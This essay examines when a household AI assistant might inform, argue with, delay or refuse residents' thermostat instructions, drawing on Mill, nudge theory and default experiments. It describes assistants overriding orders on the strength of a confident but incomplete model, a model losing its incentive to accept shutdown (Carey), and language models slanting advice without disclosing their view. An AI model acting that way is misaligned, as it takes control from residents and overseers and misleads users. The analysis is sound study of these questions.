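# When a household AI assistant should argue with, delay or override its user's instructions

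## What a household assistant controls and the ways it can resist an instruction

A household AI assistant is software that controls heating, cooling, lights, locks and appliances on instructions from the people in a home, usually given by voice. Most instructions raise no difficulty, but some cost the resident money, add load to an electricity grid already short of power, or put somebody in the house at risk. Designers have to decide whether the assistant should simply obey those instructions. Pushback is anything the assistant does to resist an instruction, from a passing remark to a flat refusal.

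### What the assistants control, and who else has a hand on it

The most familiar products in late 2026 are voice assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Amazon (2026) says its new Alexa has hundreds of millions of users, and its latest Echo Dot speaker is also a hub for lights, locks and thermostats. Google has been moving households from the older Google Assistant to Gemini for Home, which since September has let residents combine a music command and a device command in one request (Oberoi, 2026). Apple's competitor, Siri AI, runs on a home hub called HomeView, which launches on 13 November according to MacRumors (2026).

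Conversation with these assistants is still uneven. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google did not fix bugs affecting follow-up commands until November. Such bugs matter when an assistant objects to an instruction, because the resident needs a follow-up turn to answer the objection.

Learning thermostats need little or no conversation with residents. Google's Nest models build a schedule from the adjustments residents make and can switch to energy-saving temperatures when nobody is home, according to Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*. Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature also adjusts a thermostat based on whether anyone is home. A thermostat that Apple developed with Schneider Electric will bring the feature to the US and Canada in early 2027, according to Lewis (2026) in *Apple and Schneider’s new smart thermostat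 could help cut your electric bill*.

Energy agents choose when a home uses electricity. Many respond to time-of-use prices, which vary with the hour of the day. Renew Home runs one such service for Nest thermostats, making small temperature changes that move consumption to hours when electricity is cheaper or cleaner. Renew Home's *All about Energy Shift* promises customers that they can opt out or override the changes at any time. Apple plans a similar service for its own thermostat, for households with a compatible utility plan.

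An assistant can control much more than temperature. Google's rules for developers cover garage doors, gates, windows, locks, alarms, cameras and routers. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK government, 2021) require home car chargers in Britain to be able to change when and how fast they charge in response to outside signals.

A resident is seldom the only one who controls a household device. The maker chooses its default behaviour and which commands it will reject. Some utilities also pay customers for partial control of their thermostats. *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat* (Roepel, 2026) describes a Maryland programme that pays up to $80 at installation and gives summer bill credits of up to $80, and an Arizona programme that pays $50 and lets customers adjust the thermostat whenever they like. Under programme terms that Renew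 Home publishes, Google can share a household's temperature settings and any decision to opt out with the utility.

There is little evidence about landlords. Trusted Reviews mentions people who had fitted Nest devices in rental properties and disliked the idea of giving tenants access to their Google accounts. The anecdote at least shows that the person who lives with a thermostat may not be the one who holds its account.

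### Setpoints, events and overrides

A setpoint is the temperature a thermostat is set to maintain. With a cooling setpoint of 76°F, the air conditioner starts when the room warms past 76°F and stops once the room has cooled again. Most smart thermostats follow a daily schedule of setpoints, and a resident who changes one by hand creates a "hold". According to Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?*, a temporary hold lasts until the next scheduled change and a permanent hold lasts indefinitely.

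A demand response event is a period of a few hours in which a utility adjusts enrolled customers' devices to cut electricity use. Google's name for it is a Rush Hour, and Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards* sets out the sequence:

- The utility forecasts a surge in demand, typically from a heat wave or cold snap, and schedules an event.
- Residents receive a message the night before a morning event, or at least an hour before an afternoon one.
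- The thermostat may cool the house in advance, so that it needs less cooling later.
- During the event the thermostat turns cooling off at some times and runs it for short spells at others.
- Afterwards the regular schedule resumes.

The adjustment is typically up to 4°F, for three to four hours.

California has written a similar response into its building code. The California Energy Commission (2022) makes a 4°F shift the default, meaning the setting that applies if the resident does nothing, and requires that occupants can change the setpoint at any time, including during an event. The code also bars remote settings above 90°F or below 50°F unless the occupant has moved those limits, as the text in Energy Code Ace's *Appendix JA5 Technical Specifications For Occupant Controlled Smart Thermostats* shows. (Steering people by a default that they can cheaply undo is the method of libertarian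 paternalism.)

People use "override" both for a resident cancelling the utility's setting and for a utility or device cancelling the resident's. Energy Code Ace's *JA5.5 Terminology*, from an earlier edition of the California code, uses the word only for the occupant's action. In that sense, a user override is a person changing a setting that the device chose or scheduled. A lockout is when the device does not accept the user's change. The same thermostat can allow overrides and have a lockout. ACHR News (2014) described a model on which pressing the warmer or cooler button took the house out of an event, unless someone had locked the screen with a PIN. Nobody could then leave the event at the thermostat without the code.

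### The hot afternoon

At 4 pm on a hot weekday, a resident comes home and tells the assistant to set the air conditioning to 68°F. Electricity is at its most expensive of the day and the grid is strained. The household belongs to a demand response programme, which has just raised the setpoint from 74°F to 78°F for an event that runs until 7 pm. An elderly parent is asleep upstairs.

The instruction is clear and an ordinary one to give an air conditioner. Following it will raise the household's bill and add a negligible load to the grid, though the total would be large if a hundred thousand houses did the same.

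The parent is the hardest part of the case because the cooling could help or harm them. Upstairs rooms often run hotter than the rest of a house, and old people tolerate heat badly, so the parent may need the cooling. But a frail person asleep under a cold vent might be worse off at 68°F. A single thermostat in a downstairs hall is not enough to tell which applies. Separate room sensors could help (Schneider lists its own at $39.99), but without a reading from the bedroom, an assistant has poor grounds for citing the parent's welfare as a reason for or against the cooling.

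### Eight degrees of pushback

At the lowest level of resistance, the assistant complies silently. In Google's sample for developers, a user asks the assistant to turn on the lights, and it does so without asking anything first.

The assistant can also comply and inform, giving the resident what they asked for along with information. A Nest thermostat displays the words "ENERGY RUSH HOUR" during an event, and a monthly report covers the household's energy savings. The report is an example of eco-feedback, which is information or comment on energy or water use, given to change behaviour.

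An assistant can ask for confirmation before it carries out an instruction. Google's *Secondary User Verification* offers developers two forms of confirmation, a yes-or-no question and a PIN. Google requires a PIN to unlock a door or open a garage and, in Japan, a yes-or-no answer to change an air conditioner's temperature.

People welcome such questions more when the assistant is more likely to be wrong. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020), 20 people in Taiwan acted out scenes in a mock living room while a hidden experimenter switched on appliances, simulating an agent that predicted what they intended. Participants disliked the agent acting silently. Most wanted it to ask first when its confidence was low and to go ahead when its confidence was high, when some found a question redundant. The sample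 was small, and nobody in it was over 33. The simulated agent was also acting on guesses, whereas the resident at 4 pm has given a clear order, so a confirmation is useful only if the resident may not know about the price or the event.

An assistant argues when it recommends against an instruction and gives reasons. If a resident tells it to run the tumble dryer at 6 pm, it might reply that the same load will cost half as much after 10 pm and suggest waiting. Arguing is the first degree of resistance at which reactance becomes a serious worry. Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom one feels is threatened, often by doing the opposite of what was urged. A resident who feels it may run the dryer at 6 pm just to assert their freedom to choose.

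British law already requires electric car chargers to wait for a random interval of up to ten minutes before they start. The delay keeps thousands of cars from drawing power in the same second when a cheap rate begins. The owner can cancel it each time.

A Rush Hour is roughly an example of doing part of what the user asked. A household that has chosen 76°F gets some cooling, in short bursts, and the house ends up a few degrees warmer than the setting. The display shows this. If an assistant did the same thing without notice, the resident couldn't easily tell whether it was resisting the instruction or the air conditioner was weak.

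An assistant may also refuse at first but yield if the user insists. Google's *Errors and exceptions* lists standard replies for commands that a device does not carry out. If a thermostat is in energy-saving mode, for example, the resident hears that they must switch to another mode before they can change the temperature.

The last way to resist an instruction is to refuse it outright. Amazon's *Alexa.ThermostatController.ErrorResponse Interface 3* gives thermostat makers a code, UNWILLING_TO_SET_VALUE, for settings that could damage the equipment. Alexa tells the customer the type of error but doesn't pass on the maker's own message about it, so the refusal may come with very little explanation. British car chargers must also not let anyone override the off-peak hours or the random delay where doing so could endanger health or safety.

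Applied to the hot afternoon, the eight degrees look like this.

| Degree of pushback | What the assistant does at 4 pm | What the resident must do to get 68°F |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Sets 68°F, which takes the house out of the event | Nothing more |
| Inform | Sets 68°F and mentions the peak price | Nothing more |
| Ask for confirmation | Stays at 78°F and asks whether to leave the event | Say yes |
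| Argue | Stays at 78°F, recommends 74°F and gives the price and the grid as reasons | Hear the reasons and repeat the request |
| Delay | Stays at 78°F for ten minutes, then sets 68°F | Wait, or cancel the delay |
| Do part | Sets 74°F and tells the resident so | Ask again for the other six degrees |
| Refuse but yield | Declines, and explains that a second request will go through | Insist once |
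| Refuse outright | Declines and stays at 78°F until 7 pm | Use the thermostat on the wall or, under a lockout, wait |

The risk to the parent differs from row to row. If the bedroom upstairs has reached 88°F, a ten-minute delay does little harm, but a refusal that lasts until seven could put the parent in hospital. The assistant therefore needs better information about the house to push back strongly on behalf of the grid than to make a remark.

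The rows are only roughly in order. A long argument may annoy a resident more than a short delay, and the last row covers two very different situations. If only the voice assistant refuses, the resident can walk to the wall and turn the dial, which takes a minute. If the thermostat is locked too, the resident can do nothing until the event ends. Changing the temperature is enough to leave a Rush Hour, according to Nest's *How do I enroll in Rush Hour Rewards or Seasonal Savings*, but a household that does so repeatedly may lose some of its reward, depending on the utility.

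What the assistant should do at 4 pm depends on three questions. The first is how strongly it should push back, and whether anything beyond a remark about the price is ever justified. The second is for whose sake it may resist, since the resident, the other customers on the grid and the parent upstairs may each need something different. The third is how easily the resident can insist, which could take one more word, a walk to the thermostat or a wait until seven o'clock.

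## The case for obeying and, at most, informing

On the strictest view, an assistant told to set the thermostat to 68°F does so at once. It may mention that electricity is at its peak price until seven, but it says nothing more. People who hold this view believe that nobody else has the standing or the knowledge to correct a competent adult's choices about their own comfort and money, even if that adult sometimes chooses badly.

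### Mill on interference for a person's own good

The classic defence comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Under Mill's harm principle, society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill was writing about laws and the pressure of public opinion, but applying the principle to a thermostat extends it only a little, because a device that refuses a setting imposes somebody else's judgement, usually the maker's or the utility's, on a person in their own home.

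Much of the argument is that users know their own needs better than an assistant does. Mill held that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easily misapplied to particular people. Thermostat software contains many such presumptions. Perhaps hardly anyone needs 68°F at 4 pm, but somebody who has spent the day on a roof in 100°F heat may, and a sensor in the hall can't detect the difference.

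The assistant has facts that the resident lacks, such as the tariff, the event schedule and the forecast. It can tell the resident the price in one sentence, but the resident would have to explain a good deal about their day before the assistant could decide as well as they can. It is therefore easier to inform the resident and let them decide.

Mill would have allowed the assistant to go further and argue. He thought people should reason and plead with each other, and even press advice on someone who has not asked for it. One reason to stop earlier in a home is that an assistant, unlike a friend, can delay the air conditioning until the resident has listened to its argument. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill objects to taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get, because such a tax differs only in degree from a ban. A ten-minute wait whose only purpose is to put the resident off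 is open to the same objection. The assistant could avoid this objection by setting the thermostat to 68°F first and talking afterwards.

The other reason is that the adviser may have something to gain. Mill left open whether society may restrict people who make a living by encouraging others' vices. An assistant whose maker works with a utility has a similar but milder conflict of interest when it recommends 74°F. The advice may still be good, but the resident has reason to discount it.

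### The unsafe bridge

Mill's best-known exception concerns a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, *On Liberty* allows anyone to seize him and turn him back. Mill argues that this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wishes, and he "does not desire to fall into the river." If harm is possible but not certain, Mill allows a warning but not force, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. This limit does not apply to a child, a delirious person, or someone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

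Suppose a resident who lives alone tells the assistant to light the gas heater. The carbon monoxide alarm went off the last time the heater ran, while the resident was away. The assistant may hold the command, because the resident almost certainly does not want to breathe carbon monoxide. But Mill's reasoning supports a hold of only about five seconds, the time it takes to give a warning, because the resident then knows about the danger, unlike the man on the bridge.

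The peak price is a much weaker case. The resident may well know it already, and a sane person can want to pay extra for a cool room. Mill's remarks on poisons fit it better. He would let the law require a warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that the stuff is poisonous. He would not require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make legitimate use always expensive and sometimes impossible. Telling the resident the price is like requiring the label, while demanding a PIN every time someone wants cool air would be more like requiring the certificate.

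### Sugden on preferences nobody can find

One reply to Mill is that people often fail to choose what they themselves want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who favour using defaults to steer people, aim to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". If a resident's choices conflict, a planner with this aim has to work out what the resident would choose with full information, attention and self-control.

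The economist Robert Sugden argues that people may have no underlying preferences to work out. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* restates the central claim of his 2018 book. In his view, Thaler and Sunstein's method treats a person as a perfectly consistent reasoner inside an error-prone psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner reasoner would arrive at its preferences. Psychologists observe that people's choices depend on context, and Sugden thinks that their sense of what matters does too.

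Suppose a resident reads the electricity bill at breakfast and decides that 76°F is cool enough, then comes in from the street at 4 pm and asks for 68°F. The breakfast decision is not necessarily the real preference, nor the afternoon request a lapse, because the resident was cool and thinking about money when making the first and hot and thinking about heat when making the second. Even a perfect memory of the bill would not settle which of the two is right.

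Sugden therefore measures a person's interests by the options open to them. A 30-year-old choosing a pension can want a bigger one without knowing whether they will spend it on a cruise or on stray dogs at 70. A household buying an assistant in June can likewise want to be able to set any temperature in August without knowing which ones it will choose.

Sugden does accept some corrections. In an example he takes from another economist, a woman picks a yellow box because she misremembers what is inside, and would have picked the red one if she had looked. He concedes that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake. A resident who orders 68°F believing the cheap rate still applies has made the same sort of mistake.

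Sugden also accepts help with errors that people admit to. Most consumers would agree that they don't read the small print in an insurance renewal, so they could approve of a regulator who makes the important clauses stand out. He contrasts this with Sunstein's case for fuel economy rules, which assumes that car buyers give too little weight to running costs even when a label shows them. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves think they make this mistake. Anyone who wants an assistant to resist expensive cooling should have to say whether residents think they give too little weight to its cost.

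Sugden's case is weakest on self-control. Some people do want help in sticking to a decision, and Sugden admits that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting how common they are. *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Sugden, 2017) proposes testing this by counting how many people take up tools that openly constrain them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts, and they used it about 3,000 times a week, or once for every 900 users. That weekly share is small but could add up over a year. Gamblers may also be a poor guide to how people use thermostats.

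Philosophers have not settled the dispute over hidden preferences. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that distinguishing procedural from structural rationality can move it forward. The outcome may not matter much for a household device, because even if the resident has a true preference about the temperature at 4 pm, the assistant would have to infer it from a hall sensor and a record of past settings.

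### Whether informing is neutral

Sugden's argument also raises a problem for people who want assistants to inform users. If choices depend on context, they depend on how the facts are worded. An assistant could tell the resident that 68°F will cost an extra 60 cents an hour, or that an hour a day at 68°F will cost an extra $18 a month. Both are true, but the second will probably discourage more people.

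Language models also slant their advice towards their own views. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. They first forced each model to pick a side, then asked the same question in the role of a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking it through. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16% of the time when the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view.

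The questions covered politics, moral dilemmas, manners, software and the authority of AI, so the percentages may not apply to air conditioning. The models also differed a great deal. On public policy, two of the six usually declined to give a verdict. Still, a designer can't assume that an assistant told only to inform will do so impartially. A fixed message would be safer than free conversation. The assistant could give the current price and when it will fall, in the same words whether the resident is turning the cooling up or down.

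### When a machine gains by disobeying

Computer scientists have asked what obedience costs the person who gives the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, built a mathematical model of the problem. They use "robot" for any autonomous system, so a thermostat counts. Their model works like this:

1. The human and the robot share one reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The reward for an action *a* is θ·φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) lists the action's features, such as comfort and cost, and θ lists the weight the human gives each of them.
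2. The human orders an action, and sometimes gets it wrong. The probability of ordering *a* is proportional to exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β). When β is close to zero the human always orders the best action, and when β is very large the orders are random.
3. The robot estimates θ from the orders so far, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.
4. The robot takes whichever action is best according to its estimate, even if the human ordered a different one.

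A robot can do better than one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with the right model and the best possible estimate never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does strictly better if the human is not perfectly rational. Disobedience therefore helps only when the human errs and the robot's model is right.

This example uses invented numbers. The assistant has learned from months of orders to weigh a point of comfort and a point of cost equally. Its model doesn't include illness.

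| Setpoint | Comfort | Cost | Total in the assistant's model | Relief if the resident has a fever | True total with a fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68°F | 8 | −6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 74°F | 7 | −2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 78°F | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

- **No mistake.** A healthy resident orders 74°F. The assistant's model also favours 74°F, so there is nothing to gain from disobeying.
- **The resident errs and the model is right.** A healthy resident thinks the cheap rate still applies and orders 68°F. Obeying is worth 2 points and setting 74°F is worth 5, so disobeying gains 3.
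- **The model leaves something out.** A resident with a fever orders 68°F. Obeying is worth 8 points. The assistant sets 74°F, which is worth 6, so disobeying loses 2.

But the assistant hears the same order in the second and third cases. If a share *p* of orders for 68°F are mistakes, disobeying changes the average result by 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, so disobeying improves the result only if more than 40% of the orders are mistakes.

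Now suppose the assistant sets 68°F and mentions the price. The healthy resident corrects the mistake, and the feverish one leaves the setting alone. If listening to the sentence takes away a tenth of a point, the average gain is 3*p* − 0.1, which is positive once about 3% of orders are mistakes. Informing beats disobeying unless more than 95% of orders are mistakes. This assumes that residents listen and act on what they hear, which experiments would have to test.

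Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. Robots that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots that tracked extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than blindly obedient ones. The humans were simulated and had random preferences, so the results describe the logic of the problem and don't show how often real residents err.

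As the robot in the model receives more orders, it grows more certain of its estimate of what the person wants and obeys less, until it follows only the orders it calculates to be best. This is a problem for a learning thermostat that doesn't account for fever, because it will become more confident without becoming more accurate about what its user wants on sick days.

Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey for an initial period and check, for each order, whether any weighting of the factors in its model would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. For example, a model that considers only human comfort and cost can't explain why a resident keeps ordering 60°F, which is colder than people like and costs more than 68°F. The resident may be keeping a long-haired dog comfortable.

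*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports a similar test on corrections that people made to a robot during a task. The robot's confidence measure fell close to zero when a correction concerned a feature outside its model. Robots that learned from every correction, regardless of confidence, picked up significant unintended lessons. A home thermostat would make the same kind of mistake if a resident with a fever adjusted it one afternoon and it inferred that the resident no longer cared about saving money.

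Neither check catches the fever in the example, because a resident who cared enough about comfort would also order 68°F. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that errors in a robot's model of human values can remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey suggested making shutdown depend on less, for example on one small, verified piece of software working properly. For a thermostat, a wall dial that always works, whatever the assistant has inferred, would do that.

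Milli and colleagues wanted robots to lean towards obedience at first and eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow. AI models have improved enormously since 2017, which strengthens the case for letting them decide now. But an assistant that reasons well can still lack relevant facts. It cannot know about the fever, for example, unless somebody mentions it or a sensor detects it.

### Slips, mishearings, hidden dangers and people who cannot judge

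This position seems weakest when an order does not express a real choice. People who hold it can accept some pushback in those cases, mostly for the reason Mill gave for stopping a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, which is that he does not want to fall.

The easiest case is a slip. If a resident who always asks for 68°F says "58", the assistant can ask whether they meant it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives much the same behaviour for a robot designed to preserve people's power to reach their goals. The robot may ask for confirmation because it allows for human mistakes, but it eventually obeys, since otherwise the person could not reach the goal at all. On the strict view, the assistant may ask only once, and only when the instruction is unusual. If it asks every time, residents will probably learn to say yes without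 listening.

When the assistant mishears, the resident never gave the order it heard, so checking that order is not resistance. For a temperature change, saying "Setting 60" is enough, because the resident can correct it before the room warms or cools. Unlocking the front door or turning on the oven can do harm within minutes, so the assistant should ask before doing either.

When a danger is hidden, the strict view allows the assistant to delay only for as long as the warning takes. *SIGMA* (2026) contains a specification under which a language model should likewise make clear any risks the person may not have considered, then respect their choice, because they will live with the consequences. The view is harder to accept when a resident hears about the carbon monoxide and still wants the heater on. Mill does not say what to do about a man who knows the bridge will collapse and walks on,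 but the reason for holding him back no longer applies. Someone who holds the strict view consistently would have the assistant comply if only the resident is at risk. Many people will think that is wrong, and it is probably the position's hardest implication to accept. If anyone else is in the building, the harm principle no longer protects the order from interference.

Mill's principle covers only adults "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes people who cannot judge for themselves. Milli and colleagues similarly say that an owner should be able to take over from a car that is driving too fast in snow, but a child should not be able to switch on manual driving by accident. In a home, the exception would cover a toddler shouting at a speaker or a resident with dementia, such as the mother Zimmer (2016) describes in *Alzheimer's Thermostat Design*. The strict view sets no upper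 limit on how far an assistant may push back against instructions from these people.

A designer could stretch this exception too far. Mill's wording includes people who are too excited to reflect, which could be taken to cover anyone who comes home hot and irritable. But heat can also cause real confusion, so the assistant should at least question an order to turn on the heating in a 95°F house. To keep the exception narrow, a person would have to decide in advance who falls under it, as a parent does when setting up a child's profile. If the assistant could infer from an order for 68°F that the resident was unfit to give it, little of Mill's principle would be left.

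## The case for steering by defaults while keeping the exit cheap

For most of the day, nobody is giving a household assistant orders, so a rule of obedience doesn't settle what it should do. The thermostat still has to hold the house at some temperature, and the maker has usually chosen the initial setting. People who favour steering want the maker to choose it with the resident's welfare in mind and to let the resident change it with almost no effort. The steering happens when somebody writes the default schedule, and if the resident later asks for 68°F at 4 pm, the assistant obeys.

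### Why somebody has to choose a default

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that the order of the food affects what customers take. The director can arrange the food for the customers' good, at random, or to make them fat. Every arrangement affects what people eat, so the director can't avoid influencing them.

Defaults also affect what people choose. Initial enrolment in one American retirement savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out. An employer could avoid setting a default by making everyone tick yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is also a design the employer picks, and that it forces a decision on people who would rather not make one.

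Even a designer who believes in strict obedience has to choose many defaults for a voice assistant, because spoken orders leave so much out. If a resident says "make it cooler", the assistant has to decide whether that means one degree or four. If the resident says "68", it has to choose between a temporary hold and a permanent one, which could leave the house at 68°F until October.

Thaler and Sunstein also argue that people choose badly in predictable ways. In one experiment they describe, employees brought their retirement statements to a laboratory and compared three unlabelled forecasts of retirement income. One was based on the employee's own investments, and the others on the average and median choices of colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

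None of this would justify forbidding anything. Thaler and Sunstein think a libertarian can accept steering because it coerces nobody, but it coerces nobody only if people can easily leave the default.

### Better off by whose judgement

The 2003 essay calls for planners to measure welfare "as objectively as possible". By that standard, a planner could decide that 76°F is better for a household than 70°F, whatever the household thinks. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein gave the choosers the final word. Their test, which Sugden disputes, is whether choosers are better off "as judged by themselves".

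Sunstein's *Why Nudge?* (2014) draws a related distinction between correcting people's means and correcting their ends. Satellite navigation corrects means, since the driver picks the destination and the device picks the road. Suppose a resident who wants the house at 72°F sets the thermostat to 60°F, thinking the house will cool faster. A simple air conditioner cools at the same rate at either setting, so the lower one only takes the house below 72°F. An assistant that suggests 72°F corrects the resident's means. If it chooses 78°F because it thinks the resident should care more about the climate, it changes the resident's end.

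The distinction helps less when a resident wants a cool house in July and a small bill in August. Both ends are the resident's own, and a planner who favours the smaller bill can call this help with self-control. Afterwards, a designer could show the resident the bill beside the July temperatures and ask which settings to keep. The resident would at least have experienced both by then.

Planners often can't measure welfare at all. Thaler and Sunstein suggest three substitutes:

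- Choose what the majority would choose if asked.
- Require people to choose explicitly.
- Choose the default that the fewest people abandon.

The majority's choice may depend on the default they started with, in which case using that choice to justify the default is circular. A thermostat maker that already collects the data can easily count how many users change a default, but the count is informative only if people who dislike the default change it.

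### Green defaults

A default can also serve people outside the house. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, call this libertarian benevolence and use organ donation as their example. In countries that presumed consent, more than 90% of people made their organs available, compared with under 20% in the United States, where donors had to opt in. The donor gains nothing, so the default can't be justified as making donors "better off as judged by themselves". The same is true of a thermostat default that relieves the grid without saving the household money.

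In *Automatically Green*, Sunstein and Reisch (2014) extend the argument to environmental protection. Their examples include electricity contracts that supply green power unless the customer opts out, and lights that switch off in empty rooms. They think such defaults work because people take them as suggestions, changing them takes effort, and giving up what one already has feels like a loss. In some settings, they argue, a green default can do more than education, moral appeals or even large financial incentives.

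They would accept a default that costs consumers a little if it cuts emissions a lot. They also want people in financial difficulty to be able to opt out when the green option costs more. But they usually prefer asking people to choose when the planner lacks information, when interest groups may be manoeuvring, and when effects on others are small. A thermostat maker with a utility contract may know little about who lives in a given house, and the utility has an interest in what they choose. Both are reasons to ask, though the strain on the grid is a reason to set a default.

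### A schedule, a drift and an exit

The simplest application is an efficient starting schedule for the thermostat, say 76°F when people are home and 82°F when they are out. Sintov and Schultz (2017), in *Adjustable Green Defaults Can Help Make Smart Homes More Sustainable*, point out that smart devices alone do not guarantee savings, since people must also use them efficiently. A good starting schedule helps people who never program the thermostat themselves.

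A designer could have the assistant raise the cooling setpoint by half a degree a week. The model for this is Save More Tomorrow, a plan in which employees agree to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, participants went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. But those employees had signed up for the increases, while a resident who finds the house at 79°F in August and doesn't know why hasn't agreed to the change.

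A one-tap exit is easy only if the device remembers it, so the tap should stop the drift as well as change today's temperature. Decision Science News distinguishes persistent defaults, which keep a user's last change, from reverting defaults, which discard it. If the thermostat reverts every morning, a resident who prefers 74°F has to tap about 90 times over a summer.

Sunstein and Thaler describe a range of interventions, with exits that become more expensive. Translated into thermostats, it looks like this.

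| Form of steering | Sunstein and Thaler's example | Thermostat version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal paternalism | Automatic enrolment in a savings plan | The schedule starts at 76°F and one tap changes it |
| Coerced choice | Employees must say whether they want to join | The device sets no schedule until the resident picks one |
| Procedural constraint | Workers who waive age-discrimination claims get 21 days to consider and 7 to revoke | The resident must hear the cost and wait before leaving a utility programme |
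| Substantive constraint | A worker can give up protection from dismissal without cause only in return for set severance pay | The resident can leave an event, but can't go below 72°F until it ends |
| Heavy penalty | A fine for riding a motorcycle without a helmet | The resident pays $50 to leave an event |

The minimal version of libertarian paternalism best fits the idea of a "cheap exit". Sunstein and Thaler admit that a libertarian paternalist who makes opting out very burdensome differs little from an ordinary paternalist.

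Their account of cooling-off periods is also a reason not to delay the air conditioning. They write that such periods make most sense when people rarely make the decision and emotions are running high. A resident at 4 pm may be irritable, but has probably set a thermostat hundreds of times. Leaving a utility programme permanently is a rarer decision, so a day to reconsider would be easier to defend.

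Sunstein and Thaler's advice on how much choice to offer suggests that some household settings suit defaults better than others. People gain most from choosing when they know what they like, can predict what each option will feel like, and have different tastes. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of ice cream flavours, and room temperature is similar. Choosing when a car charges is more like choosing between investment funds. Few people care whether charging starts at 11 pm or 2 am, and fewer can work out the cost. A designer who follows this advice would steer appliance timing with some confidence and bedroom temperature only gently.

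### What happened when researchers turned the heating down

The best-known test of thermostat defaults was a randomised experiment in an office building of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*. During the winter heating season, they lowered the default settings on office thermostats and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. Employees could turn the heating back up, within the building's maximum.

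For every 1°C that Brown and colleagues lowered the default thermostat setting, the setting that office occupants chose fell by 0.38°C on average. The researchers attributed 65% of that fall, or about 0.25°C, to occupants' behaviour. The default had less influence on people who had been more likely to adjust their thermostats before the experiment. The researchers found no evidence that results differed between shared and single offices, which is mildly encouraging for homes with several residents.

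A 2°C cut lowered the settings people chose by less than a 1°C cut did. The smaller cut probably left people only slightly cool, while the larger one made them uncomfortable enough to get up and change the thermostat. Once there, they probably had no reason to undo only part of the cut. Research Live's *New frontiers* compares this result with a British pension scheme that set its default contribution at a relatively high 12%. Only 25% of employees kept that rate, and 60% moved to a lower one.

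Office workers don't pay for their heating, so the experiment can't show how people respond when the default also saves them money. It does suggest that an overly ambitious default can save less energy than a more modest one.

A larger experiment, Nelson-Poteet's *Nudgeable, to a Degree* (2025), found stickier defaults. It covered 566 dormitory rooms at the University of Delaware, where students could shift their room's temperature range by up to 3°F either way. Over four weeks in autumn, university staff remotely lowered the default in most rooms, either straight to the lowest setting or by 1°F a week. They restored the default twice a week in some rooms and every weekday in others. They didn't tell the students about the study until afterwards.

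By the fourth week, the treated groups averaged between 2.8°F and 2.9°F below the normal range. The untreated rooms averaged 1.7°F below it, because many students preferred cooler rooms anyway. Two weeks after the resets stopped, more than three quarters of the treated rooms were still at the default all week. The gradual schedule worked no better than the abrupt one.

That last result weakens the case for slow drift. Somasundaram, Koch and Lim (2023), in *Raising the AC temperature in the tropics*, found the opposite in a randomised trial of air conditioning. People who raised the temperature by 1°C and later by another 1°C ended up with warmer settings than people who raised it by 2°C at once, and the difference lasted after the trial. But these participants had incentives and knew about each step, so the trial is better evidence for agreeing on gradual targets than for a thermostat that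 slowly raises its own setting.

Defaults may not influence people when changing them takes no effort. Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto, in *Nudges for People Who Think*, asked people to choose a hypothetical thermostat setting, with defaults from 14°C to 32°C. The choices showed no systematic relation to the default. Participants talked about comfort and cost, and often suspected a trick when the default looked extreme. On a questionnaire, every temperature is equally easy to pick, so inertia has little effect. If inertia explains much of the influence of defaults in real buildings, making them effortless to change would also weaken that influence.

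### Whether defaults bypass reason

In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that steering can reduce people's autonomy without removing any option, because autonomy includes control over one's own deliberation. Telling a resident the price gives them something to consider, whereas a default that works because they never get round to changing it bypasses their deliberation.

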